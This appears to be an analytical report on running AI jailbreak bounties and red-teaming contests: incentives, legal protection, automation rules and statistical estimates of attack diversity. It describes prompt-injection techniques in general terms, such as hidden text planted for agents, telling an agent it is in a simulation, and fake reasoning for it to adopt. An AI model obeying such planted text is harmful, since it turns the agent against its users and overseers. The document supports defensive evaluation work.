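Developers may need some vetted testers in any case. According to a summary by the Future of Life Institute (2025), developers that sign the EU's code of practice for AI must, with some exceptions, use qualified outside evaluators who follow strict confidentiality protocols. A contest open to anybody probably wouldn't meet that requirement by itself.

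### What confidentiality does to incentives

A non-disclosure agreement reduces the reward for finding a jailbreak if it prevents the finder from publishing. Suppose a jailbreak earns a red teamer $25,000, and publishing it would bring another $10,000 in better job prospects. A ban on publishing cuts the total value of the find from $35,000 to $25,000, a loss of 29%. The loss is greatest for people without an established reputation, who are the most likely to need the credit.

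Confidentiality also makes it harder to check the organiser. If a developer rejects a valid report, or announces that nobody found a serious weakness, a participant with evidence to the contrary can't publish it. Even an honest developer may do this if it misjudges an answer or defines success narrowly. Organisers could let participants take disputes to an outside reviewer who has signed the same confidentiality agreement. The UK AI Security Institute did similar work when it heard appeals in Gray Swan's 2025 contest.

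When participants can't see each other's jailbreaks, they have to find their own, which should make the search more varied. But secrecy also prevents anyone else from building on an attack or testing it on another company's model.

Gray Swan requires participants in its weekly Proving Ground challenges to keep their jailbreaks private until 30 days after the event, so they can't copy each other while it is running but can learn from each other later. The company also hides the models' names and may disqualify people who try to identify them. This should discourage people from choosing targets by reputation, or from reusing an attack because they know it worked on a particular company's model.

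The case against publishing a jailbreak is strongest before the developer has responded. Suppose the developer needs a month to widen a filter, and there is a 10% chance that an attacker would find the same jailbreak independently in that time. Publishing immediately raises the chance that attackers have it from 10% to nearly 100%. Publishing a month later does less damage, although variants may still work and other companies' models may be vulnerable.

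Publishing attack techniques can put other models at risk. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that FAR.AI recombined publicly documented techniques and found 448 universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5 and 249 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. But two developers had defended against the techniques, and it's easier to defend against a technique that one knows about. If the finders had reported the techniques only to Anthropic, under an agreement never to publish, the other three developers would have had to discover them for themselves.

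For most jailbreaks, delaying publication seems better than permanent secrecy. The organiser could tell other developers first, then publish the general type of technique and the number of attempts it took, without the prompt itself. The right delay depends on how much harm the prompt could do. LMSYS's *RedTeam Arena* (2024) announced a platform whose first game challenged players to make models say rude words, and planned to release the attack data after a short delay. Such prompts are hardly dangerous, but one that unlocks detailed biology answers may never be safe to print in full.

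### Legal protection and account bans

People who attack a model without an invitation usually break its terms of service. They may lose their accounts, and in principle the developer could sue them. A safe harbour, like the one in Anthropic's software bounty, protects those who test in good faith and follow published rules. HackerOne's version for software does not cover research done for extortion, for example.

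In 2024, Longpre and colleagues found that AI developers' safe harbours covered traditional security problems, such as unauthorised access to accounts, but not jailbreaks. They knew of researchers who had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney while doing public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its image generator copied existing work. Suspensions without refunds can quickly cost a researcher hundreds of dollars. Longpre's group drew these cases from their own and their colleagues' experience, so the cases show that suspensions happened but not how often.

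Longpre and colleagues asked developers for two commitments:

- **A legal safe harbour.** The developer promises not to sue, treats the research as authorised under US computer law and waives any terms of service that forbid it. In return, researchers avoid harming users, report flaws promptly and keep them confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.
- **A technical safe harbour.** The developer makes all reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts, offers a transparent appeal and restores any account it has wrongly suspended.

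A company's promise not to sue gives researchers little protection if the company alone decides who acted in good faith, as Meta and Anthropic did at the time. Longpre and colleagues considered the most important condition to be that companies not make this decision alone. Even a good promise doesn't protect researchers from criminal prosecution. The US Justice Department said in 2022 that it would not charge people for good-faith security research, but a HackerOne lawyer said in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that this policy doesn't necessarily cover all AI research.

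The technical promise is harder to keep, since a researcher and a criminal can send the same messages. Longpre and colleagues suggest letting universities or nonprofits approve researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse. The alternative is to let people appeal after they lose their accounts. Approval in advance seems more useful for a bounty, because someone who loses an account for two weeks of a three-week event gains little from winning the appeal.

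OpenAI responded to an early draft by extending its safe harbour to academic research on model safety, though Longpre and colleagues still found its scope ambiguous. Klyman, Longpre and colleagues presented the case to policymakers in *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (February 2025), repeating that no major developer offered comprehensive protection. Their evidence was the 2024 review of seven companies, so it doesn't show whether policies had changed since.

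The Future of Life Institute (2025) found that Anthropic and OpenAI each gave safety researchers around $1,000 in credits but still applied their standard usage policies. A researcher could therefore receive free access to a model and still risk a ban for trying to jailbreak it.

HackerOne (2026) introduced a safe harbour specifically for AI research in January. Companies that adopt it agree not to take legal action over good-faith research on their own AI systems, to grant limited exemptions from their terms of service, and to support researchers if someone else makes a claim against them. This is close to the legal half of the 2024 proposal, but the commitments HackerOne lists don't include protection from account bans. HackerOne named no adopters. It names Anthropic as a customer, but customers have to adopt the safe harbour separately.

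Adoption may be slow. pwnkit's *HackerOne Program Audit* (2026) found that 171 of 590 programmes (29%) had adopted HackerOne's older safe harbour for software, from 2022. The data are private, so nobody else can check that figure.

Anthropic promises not to sue people who follow the rules of its software bounty, but that promise is still narrower than what Longpre and colleagues wanted. According to CyberScoop, Anthropic's disclosure policy defines good faith as testing "for the sole purpose" of identifying a reportable vulnerability, so someone who tests mainly to write a paper, or out of curiosity, might not qualify.

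In 2026, the clearest permission to attempt a dangerous jailbreak therefore comes with admission to a vetted programme. Public contests avoid most of the problem because participants attack through the contest's own platform, with the sponsors' consent, and so presumably don't risk their personal accounts.

### How many people take part

Estimates of Gray Swan's community range from 15,000 to more than 23,000, and neither number counts active red teamers. Forbes describes the 15,000 as security experts who use the Arena, but Kahn explains that the number measures participation in the Arena's Discord channel. This fits an undated DiscordHunt listing that shows 12,158 members on Gray Swan's Discord, 1,175 of them online. Gray Swan's *Test Safety at Scale* claims more than 23,000 "adversarial researchers" but doesn't explain whom it counts. The figure may include everyone who has ever registered.

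Far fewer than 15,000 people compete. Almost 2,000 entered the spring 2025 contest, and 464 (about 3% of 15,000) entered the later one on indirect prompt injection. A developer that wants to know how much scrutiny its model received should ask how many people attacked it, and for how long.

Participant counts are unreliable elsewhere too. According to Stormrae, roughly 2,500 people attended a public exercise at the 2023 DEF CON hacker conference. Foreign Policy's *Inside the White House-Backed Effort to Hack AI* (2023) reports 2,200 sessions of 50 minutes each and says some people queued again, so there were fewer than 2,200 participants unless people shared sessions.

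### Who they are and what they want

The DEF CON exercise attracted hackers, students and government officials. They needed little technical skill because they attacked chatbots by typing messages. Gray Swan's early contests were similar, which helps explain how a lawyer could do so well.

Many participants want something besides money. Kameron Bettridge, the security engineer who earned $10,000 over almost a year, told Forbes that he had never fully supported AI and sometimes just found it funny to watch a model fail. RedTeam Arena quickly attracted thousands of users with a game and a leaderboard. People will therefore attack models for fun, at least when the task is easy and amusing, but they may not spend weeks on a difficult biology question for the same reward.

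Jobs are a more serious incentive. By June 2025, Gray Swan (2025) had hired more than ten contractors, several full-time employees and some interns from its participants, and had paid out over $370,000 in prizes. One contest drew almost 2,000 entrants, so few can have been hired. Still, a student may value a small chance of a career more than a small chance of a $1,000 prize.

Proving Ground rewards participants mainly with reputation. They earn ten points for each break, along with skill labels and a public profile they can show to employers. Fixed points per break reward volume, as equal cash payments do. An organiser could instead award a label only for a technique the participant hasn't used before.

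We know little about how common these motives are, because journalists tend to interview successful participants and people who lose interest quickly rarely explain why.

### A smaller pool of capable people

Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn in October 2026 that the pool of capable red teamers has shrunk because the work has changed. In the first contest, in 2024, clever participants could usually jailbreak even the best-protected chatbots within about a day. Attacking an agent may involve planting hidden text on a website or an image in a forum, which is harder to set up.

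Fredrikson also said that the Discord community hadn't shrunk, but only because Gray Swan had worked hard to keep people engaged. The pool of capable people could still have shrunk, but he gave no figure for it. A shrinking pool could explain the drop from almost 2,000 entrants to 464, but so could the prize money, which was less than a quarter as large in the later contest.

He doesn't think newcomers need a technical degree. He thinks an undergraduate from another field could become fairly competent without years of experience. If he is right, organisers can enlarge the pool of participants by training people.

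Strict vetting does more harm as the pool of capable attackers shrinks. If only 50 people can break an agent, a developer whose application process loses half of them is far worse off than if 5,000 people could break it. A long list of approved testers may also overstate how much testing time is available. CyberScoop reports that some members of OpenAI's network of vetted red teamers take part for as little as five to ten hours a year.

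### Why contests require a human

In Proving Ground, Gray Swan lets participants use AI tools to help write a jailbreak, but they have to send every message by hand, not with a script. According to Kahn, Gray Swan also requires a person to drive each agent under attack, and it bars anyone caught ignoring an agent that does things it shouldn't.

The rule about supervision is mainly a safety measure, because an agent with tools might find an unknown flaw and escape from the test environment, a risk Gray Swan monitors. The ban on scripts probably has more to do with volume. Someone who sends a message every 30 seconds for two hours a day makes 240 attempts, which cost the organiser $4.80 at 2 cents each. A script that sends one every second makes 86,400 attempts a day, which cost more than $1,700.

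Gray Swan also has a commercial reason. Forbes reports that it uses data from human red teamers to train Shade, its automated attacker, and Cygnal, a filter it sells to protect AI products. If participants ran automated attackers, the company would increasingly train Shade on the output of other machines.

### What AI has done to security contests

Organisers of AI contests can learn from capture-the-flag competitions, in which security enthusiasts solve puzzles to find hidden strings called flags. *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (Macaulay, Bouabid and colleagues, 2026) reports that the top team at one event used AI to solve 27 of 30 challenges. The remaining three included a video game on a physical console and a task that required players to deceive the organisers in person.

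Money has become more important. Macaulay and colleagues report that one team spent about $8,000 on model use at a single competition in October 2025. One of their three interviewees, a player, said he used to feel he had a fighting chance but now finds that dozens of teams have already solved everything. With so few interviews, his loss of motivation may not be typical.

A larger comparison suggests that AI helps weaker teams most. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* covers a 72-hour contest in which 958 human-only teams and 120 teams with AI agents each attempted at least one challenge. About 73% of the AI teams solved at least one, compared with 46% of the human-only teams. The AI teams' solve rate was 3.2 times that of the human-only teams overall, but 1.69 times among the top 5%, and the best human-only team solved more challenges than the best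 AI team.

These figures don't isolate the effect of AI, because teams weren't randomly assigned to use it. People who can set up an agent may also be more skilled or more committed. But if the pattern holds for attacks on AI models, a ban on automation would most help average participants keep their rankings.

### How organisers enforce the rules

Organisers can enforce a ban on AI assistance in person by supervising the room and restricting the network. One finalist still reached an AI feature through a search page before the organisers detected it with network checks. Macaulay and colleagues think the incentives in online contests favour cheating unless the organiser makes detection more likely or the prize less attractive.

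The organisers of RitzSec, an online contest that allowed limited AI use, banned around a hundred teams after it closed. They asked every team eligible for a prize to explain its solutions in writing, and interviewed the top teams about the hardest challenges. They also looked for invented flags, which AI models often submit and people almost never do. They used solving times only to decide whom to investigate, because a skilled team can also be fast.

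Another contest, Silly CTF, set a trap by including a challenge with a warning that anyone who submitted its flag would be banned. AI agents submitted it anyway, but this kind of trap works only until people hear about it.

Written explanations and interviews should suit AI contests too. An organiser could ask the top 20 participants to explain how they developed an attack, then to adapt it to a new target while a judge watches. Someone who had only run a script would find this difficult. Checking everybody would take too long, but a small group usually wins most of the prize money.

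Gray Swan's rule is easier to enforce than a complete ban, because the company can see the timing of messages but not who wrote them. It leaves a large gap, though, because a participant can run a program overnight to search for attacks on another model and then paste in the best ones.

### What a ban on automated attackers leaves out

Real attackers can use automated tools even if a contest's rules forbid them. OpenAI trained an automated attacker, GPT-Red, by having it attack other models while they learned to resist. One of GPT-Red's creators says in MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red* (2026) that it is better than a human red teamer at finding exactly which version of an attack works. OpenAI also says it found a type of prompt injection that its researchers hadn't seen before. Both claims come from the people who built it, but if they are even partly right, a model that withstands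 hand-typed attacks in a contest may still be easy to break with software.

FAR.AI's results suggest that automation works best with human guidance. The company ran 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 expert-guided ones on each model. The random attacks found 63 universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5 and 18 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the totals imply that the expert-guided attacks found another 385 and 231. Per attack, expert guidance found about 12 times as many on Grok and 26 times as many on Gemini. A rule against scripts prevents entrants from combining human judgement with automated testing in this way.

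Automated testing also lets a developer estimate the cost of finding a jailbreak, which is hard to do with a contest between people. FAR.AI put this cost at roughly $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini. It spent more than $14,200 on two other models without finding a universal jailbreak. A person with a new idea could still break those models, since the search used only known techniques.

An organiser could run a separate division for automated attackers, with a fixed budget for model use and a closed test environment. Each division would need worthwhile prizes. KalmarCTF, a security contest, had a scoreboard for people who competed without AI but offered no prizes for it, and Macaulay and colleagues expect few people to enter a division like that. If both divisions attacked the same models, the organiser could also see which attacks people find that the software misses.

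## Measuring the variety of attacks and what remains unfound

Suppose two contests each produce 100 breaks. In the first, participants use ten techniques ten times each. In the second, they use one technique 91 times and nine others once each. Both contests have the same number of breaks and techniques, but a filter that blocks the most common technique would stop 10% of the attacks from the first contest and 91% of those from the second.

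Ecologists have the same problem when they compare forests, and one of their measures works here too. If *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on are the shares of breaks that use each technique, the effective number of techniques is

1 / (*p*₁² + *p*₂² + …)

This gives 10 for the first contest and about 1.2 for the second. Before calculating this number, the organiser has to decide when two attacks use the same technique. It can remove exact copies, group attacks by their wording or sort them into a list of techniques. It can instead count how many targets participants broke.

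### Exact copies and similar wording

Removing exact copies, as Dziemian and colleagues did in the indirect-injection contest, takes almost no effort but misses any copy that differs by even one character. In *Adversarial Nibbler*, the contest on image generators, the 1,518 submissions contained 1,240 different prompts, so removing exact copies shortened the list by 18%. Many versions of the same trick remained, such as describing red wine, paint or jam to get a picture that looked like blood.

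Software can find some of these near-copies by comparing text embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, and the software compares two texts by the angle between their embeddings. The cosine of that angle is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction and about 0 when the texts have nothing in common.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* used embeddings to look for attack templates in Gray Swan's spring 2025 contest. It embedded every successful single-message attack and retrieved the 100 most similar attacks for each. It then linked two attacks if their similarity was above 0.9 and they targeted different behaviours. Attacks joined by a chain of links formed a cluster. The published clusters each cover at least five behaviours and two models, with an average similarity above 0.9.

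Requiring a high average is useful because chains can connect attacks that aren't very similar. If attacks A and B have a similarity of 0.9, and so do B and C, the similarity between A and C can be as low as 0.62.

This method is good at finding templates that a participant reuses by changing only the harmful request. Most of the successful attacks, however, were closely tailored to one behaviour and model. The method leaves out attacks that took several messages, and it can fail to match two attacks that use the same trick if one participant sets it in a hospital and another in a bank. It can also group two different tricks because both are set in hospitals.

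The choice of similarity threshold also affects which clusters are found. For the indirect-injection contest, Dziemian and colleagues linked attacks with a similarity above 0.8 and kept clusters that covered at least three scenarios. They found five clusters, with 117 attacks in total. The largest, which covered 21 scenarios and nine models, contained 63 attacks in which the attacker told the agent it was in a simulation. A threshold of 0.9 would probably have split some clusters, since the average similarity within three of them was below 0.85. An organiser should therefore report results at several thresholds.

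Four of the five clusters each came from a single person, and those four people wrote 98 of the 117 attacks. Two people with the same idea will rarely write it in nearly the same words, so the clusters may reflect how individuals reuse their own text more than how many participants knew a technique.

Comparing attacks within one scenario removes most of the differences in subject matter. The 2025 researchers did this for a behaviour called "Purchase item", using embeddings of the full conversations. They grouped the attacks with DBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense groups of points, and the groups roughly matched broad strategies. DBSCAN leaves isolated points ungrouped, so a developer looking for rare techniques should read those attacks first.

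### Lists of techniques

A person can recognise the same trick in a hospital and in a bank, so a list of techniques avoids the main weakness of embeddings. For a large contest, people need help from software to make the list. Dziemian and colleagues used four steps:

1. A language model described up to eight strategies in each submission, which produced more than 150,000 descriptions.
2. Software grouped the descriptions into nearly 1,000 clusters by their embeddings.
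3. Language models named the clusters and reduced them to a short list.
4. The researchers checked this list by hand and settled on 27 strategies.

They then labeled every attempt with its strategies, four on average. There are 17,550 ways to choose four strategies out of 27. The contest could therefore have had 27 techniques or thousands, depending on whether a new combination of old strategies counts as a new technique.

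The 27 strategies are also broad. The most successful one, planting fake reasoning for the agent to adopt as its own, succeeded in 4.3% of the attempts that used it, compared with 3.2% of all attempts. Even this strategy usually failed, so a strategy label leaves out much of what makes an attack work.

A list of categories based on past attacks can't include a technique that nobody has tried. Whoever labels a new technique has to choose the nearest category or "other". In *Adversarial Nibbler*, participants chose "no concrete attack" or "other attack" for 56% of submissions. The organisers read the participants' free-text descriptions and found two more families of attacks, one based on wordplay and one on gaps in the models' knowledge of religion, culture and history.

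People also label the same attack differently. Participants said 164 submissions combined safe concepts in an unsafe way, but a majority of the five professional raters agreed on that label for only one. Participants reported coded language in 147 submissions, while a majority of raters saw it in 336. Neither set of labels is clearly right, because participants knew what they had intended while raters could judge only what they saw. An organiser should have at least two people label the same sample and publish how often they agree.

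### Coverage of targets

Counting the targets that participants broke doesn't require defining a technique. In the indirect-injection contest, participants broke Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. A developer can see from these results where its safeguards are weak, which a count of techniques doesn't show.

Attacks with very little variety can still achieve high coverage. The simulation template alone worked in 21 scenarios. NIST reports that attacks developed against robust models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones, but not the other way round. The 44 attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 that Dziemian and colleagues reran succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. A participant with one strong attack could therefore break most of the models.

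Coverage also stops being informative once it reaches 100%, as it did in the spring 2025 contest.

### Why rising breaks don't show new techniques

Dziemian and colleagues found a steady rise in breaks, which shows that even the robust models continued to fail under sustained attack. The rise doesn't show that participants kept finding new techniques, because copying one template to target after target would produce the same pattern. For several models, breaks began to rise faster somewhere between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, possibly because participants had found an effective strategy and begun to reuse it. For Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1, breaks increased sharply around the time participants discovered templates that worked widely.

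A steady overall success rate can also hide changes among individuals. It may hardly change if skilled participants improve while newcomers with lower success rates join.

To see whether participants are still finding new techniques, an organiser should plot the number of distinct techniques against the number of attempts. If the line flattens while the number of breaks keeps rising, participants are mostly reusing techniques already found.

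### Estimating what nobody has found

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies methods from ecology to fuzzing, in which a program tests software by generating large numbers of inputs. Each input is like an animal that a biologist catches, and the path it takes through the code is like the animal's species. Böhme's main hypothesis is that the rare species already found contain almost all the available information about the species still missing. A biologist who has caught many species only once has probably missed many others.

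Suppose an organiser sorts 200 breaks into 25 techniques, of which ten appear once and five appear twice. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next break uses a new technique is the number of techniques seen once, divided by the number of breaks:

10 / 200 = 5%

The Chao1 estimate of the total number of techniques is

*S* + ((*n* − 1) / *n*) × *f*₁² / (2*f*₂)

where *S* is the number of techniques found, *n* is the number of breaks, and *f*₁ and *f*₂ are the numbers of techniques seen once and twice. Here it gives 25 + (199/200) × 100/10, or about 35. Ecologists treat this as a minimum, because there may be many species too rare to affect either count.

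The contest has therefore missed at least ten techniques, but together they would account for only about 5% of further breaks by the same crowd. A filter that stopped all 25 known techniques would do very well in a repeat of the contest, but much worse against an attacker who deliberately searched for a technique the contest had missed.

Böhme also gives a formula for how many new species further sampling will find. In this example, another 200 breaks should reveal about six new techniques. The 200 after that should reveal only two or three, though Böhme notes that ecologists normally advise against predicting beyond twice the original sample. Tripling the number of breaks would therefore increase the number of techniques by only about a third.

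In Böhme's own example, an early Chao1 estimate was about 18% too high, even though Chao1 is supposed to give a minimum. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, a fuzzer had found 4,944 paths through an image-processing program. It had reached 447 of them once and 70 twice, which gave an estimated total of about 6,370. After a week, the estimate was 5,408, and the fuzzer had found 5,392 of those paths.

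This was probably because the fuzzer adapts, building new inputs from earlier ones that reached new paths. In the same test, the share of the program's statements that the fuzzer had reached jumped from 70.5% to 83.3% in five minutes, though the formula had predicted 71.7%. Böhme attributes this jump to adaptive sampling too. Red teamers also adapt, and one discovery can lead to a family of attacks. Böhme found that the estimates improved as the fuzzer generated more inputs, but a contest produces only thousands of breaks, compared with a fuzzer's millions of inputs.

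### How prize rules distort the estimate

Both estimates assume that every break is an independent random draw from the same mix of techniques, and that the organiser can tell which technique each break uses. The table shows how the example changes when these assumptions fail.

| What happens | Breaks | Techniques seen once | Techniques seen twice | Chance that the next is new | Estimated total |
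|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the original example) | 200 | 10 | 5 | 5% | 35 |
| Finders copy each one-off technique to two more targets | 220 | 0 | 5 | 0% | 25 |
| The organiser mistakes five reworded copies for new techniques | 200 | 15 | 5 | 7.5% | 52 |
| The organiser rejects every repeat | 25 | 25 | 0 | 100% | None |

Paying for each break encourages participants to copy known attacks. In the second row, this copying makes the search look complete even though participants have discovered nothing new. Paying for novelty inflates the estimate instead, because participants have a reason to make copies look like new techniques. Counting just five copies as new techniques in 200 breaks raises the estimated total from 35 to 52.

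The last row shows a risk for organisers that pay only for the first report. They needn't pay for duplicates, but they should still record them, because the formulas depend on how often people find the same thing. Participants also need a reason to submit duplicates, such as a few leaderboard points.

It helps to count people instead of breaks. A technique then counts as "seen once" if only one person found it, however many times that person used it. The organiser also has to allow for attacks that combine several techniques. Böhme extends the method to inputs that belong to more than one species, which suits attacks like those in the indirect-injection contest, which combined four strategies on average.

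Counting people doesn't help if they all learned from the same online guide, or if a whole group of attackers is missing. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, a benchmark in which language models attack other models, three attacking models together found up to 2.4 times as many unique successful attacks as the best one did alone. An estimate based on one of those attackers would cover only what that attacker could find, which might be much less than what the others could.

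### Paying for new techniques

An organiser can ask people to judge novelty. For its DEF CON contest, Gray Swan proposed separate prizes for the most elegant attack, the best use of persuasion, the wildest idea and the successful conversation with the fewest tokens. The first three depend on the judges' taste, so a participant can put a known technique in a stranger story. The story might be new to the judges even though the known technique is what gets past the safeguards.

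Judges can test whether an unusual part of an attack, such as a story, is a new technique by removing it and trying the attack again. If the attack works just as often without the story, the story isn't a new technique. Judges need to run both versions many times, since a single success or failure may be due to chance.

*Adversarial Nibbler* planned to calculate creativity by formula. Its 2023 proposal combined five things:

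- how many kinds of attack a participant used
- how many types of harm the images showed
- how many groups of people the images targeted
- how much the prompts varied in meaning
- how much the participant's plainer rewrites of those prompts varied in meaning.

The top-scoring 10% of participants would receive a badge and a boost on the leaderboard. In the first round, the organisers multiplied each participant's total for successful attacks by a creativity score.

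Participants can influence every part of the formula without finding a new technique. If the organisers rely on participants' own labels, participants can raise the score by choosing a different category for each submission. They can also raise it by varying the subject. For example, jam and red paint have different meanings, but using either one to stand in for blood is the same trick.

Multiplying the scores also still rewards volume. Someone with 100 successful prompts and a multiplier of 1 would beat someone with 40 prompts and a multiplier of 2. One participant in *Adversarial Nibbler* tried about 7,161 prompts and supplied about 37% of all submissions. To keep that person from dominating the analysis, the organisers used only a random 147 of the participant's 566 submissions and repeated the analysis ten times. The contest had no version without the creativity score, so we can't tell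 from its results whether the score made people more inventive. It offered a leaderboard and a chance to publish at a workshop, and people might respond differently to cash.

A third option is to pay less each time somebody repeats a technique. If the first break with a technique earns $100 and each repeat earns half as much as the one before, the organiser never pays more than $200 for a technique. But a participant could submit one attack and 20 reworded copies. If the organiser mistakes four of the copies for new techniques, the participant earns about $600.

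Participants can easily get around software that measures similarity if the embedding model and the threshold are public. They can compare texts themselves and change words until the similarity falls just below the threshold. The organiser can make this harder by keeping the threshold secret and deciding on novelty only after the contest closes, but participants will then have less idea what they will earn.

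The Zero Day Initiative, which runs a software hacking contest, requires every entry to be "a separate and unique exploit chain", meaning a distinct sequence of flaws that together give control of a system. Reviewers can enforce this rule by tracing the flaws in the code. For AI attacks, the closest equivalent is to block known techniques and see what still works, as Microsoft did in its follow-up contest.

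An organiser could turn this into a payment rule by training a filter on all earlier attacks and machine-made paraphrases of them, then paying a novelty bonus only for attacks that get past it. A reworded attack could still earn the bonus by getting past the filter, but the developer would want to know about that anyway. The filter would have to let most innocent requests through, because one that blocks nearly everything would also block new techniques.

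### What it means when nobody wins

If *n* independent attempts all fail, the organiser can estimate an upper limit on the success rate, *p*. The chance that all *n* fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. After 300 failures, the organiser can therefore be 95% confident that the success rate of similar attempts is below about 1%.

This limit applies only to attempts like those participants made. The version of Anthropic's classifiers in the bounty withstood 569,000 queries without a complete break. If each query had been an independent attempt, the upper limit on the success rate would have been about one in 190,000. Experts outside the bounty still found universal jailbreaks for that version.

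One person's attempts aren't independent of each other, so it is safer to let *n* be the number of people. If 100 people all fail, up to about 3% of similar people might still succeed with the same effort, which would be up to about 300 of 10,000 equally motivated outsiders. This estimate assumes that the 100 participants are typical, which is unlikely if the best red teamers stayed away because they thought the reward was too low or didn't want to sign a non-disclosure agreement.

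Another estimate uses failed attempts directly. According to *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018), when a fuzzer has found no errors, the Good-Turing estimate gives an upper limit on the chance that the next input exposes one. To apply this to a bounty, the organiser would sort the failed attempts by approach. If 50 approaches each appear only once in 10,000 attempts, the chance that the next attempt uses a new approach is about 0.5%, so the chance that it succeeds with a new approach is at most about 0.5%.

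This limit is less reliable for AI models than for software. When a fuzzer has tried a path without causing a crash, testers can reasonably set that path aside. But a model can refuse an attack once and comply the next time, so an approach that has failed may still work.

The rules also affect how often attacks succeed. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, 0% to 1% of attacks succeeded when only the attacker's first message counted, and 8.3% to 19.0% succeeded when attackers could respond to earlier refusals for 15 rounds. The scenarios, attacking models and target models were the same, so a test with one message would have missed most of the weaknesses.

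A failed search is stronger evidence that a model has no jailbreak if the search was likely to find one. Suppose a developer initially thinks there is a 50% chance that its model has a universal jailbreak. If the bounty had an 80% chance of finding an existing jailbreak, a failed search lowers the developer's estimate to 17%. With a 10% chance, the estimate falls only to 47%.

A developer can measure that chance by including a target with a known weakness, such as an older version of the model, without telling participants which one it is. If nobody breaks the older version either, the failure to break the new one is weak evidence that the new one is secure. Contests with many models provide a rough version of this check, because the same people attack both weak and strong models. The check works best when the known weakness is about as hard to find as the ones the developer fears.

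### Which effort data to publish

For one set of Arena results, Gray Swan's hazard tracker lists 4,508 red teamers, 5.7 million attempts and 157,308 breaks, which is much more useful than the number of breaks alone. The tracker counts each user message as an attempt, whereas Dziemian and colleagues counted a complete interaction with the agent. The tracker's 2.8% success rate therefore isn't directly comparable with the 3.2% in the indirect-injection contest.

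Averages hide who did the work. The tracker's figures come to about 1,264 attempts per red teamer, but this could mean that everyone tried hard or that a few hundred people made nearly all the attempts. An organiser should publish at least:

- how many people applied, gained access and made at least one attempt
- how many attempts and hours each person spent, as a distribution without names, and what counted as an attempt
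- how many participants had broken a comparable model before
- the rewards, attempt limits, feedback and rules on automated tools
- the dates and the exact version of the model and its filters
- how many submissions succeeded partly, repeated an earlier one or failed, with the reasons for rejection
- how many distinct techniques participants tried, including those that never worked, and how the organiser told techniques apart.

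None of this requires publishing an attack. An organiser that used automated attackers should also report how much it spent, as FAR.AI did for *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*. "No universal jailbreak after spending $14,200" gives readers a much better idea of how hard the organiser looked than "no universal jailbreak found".
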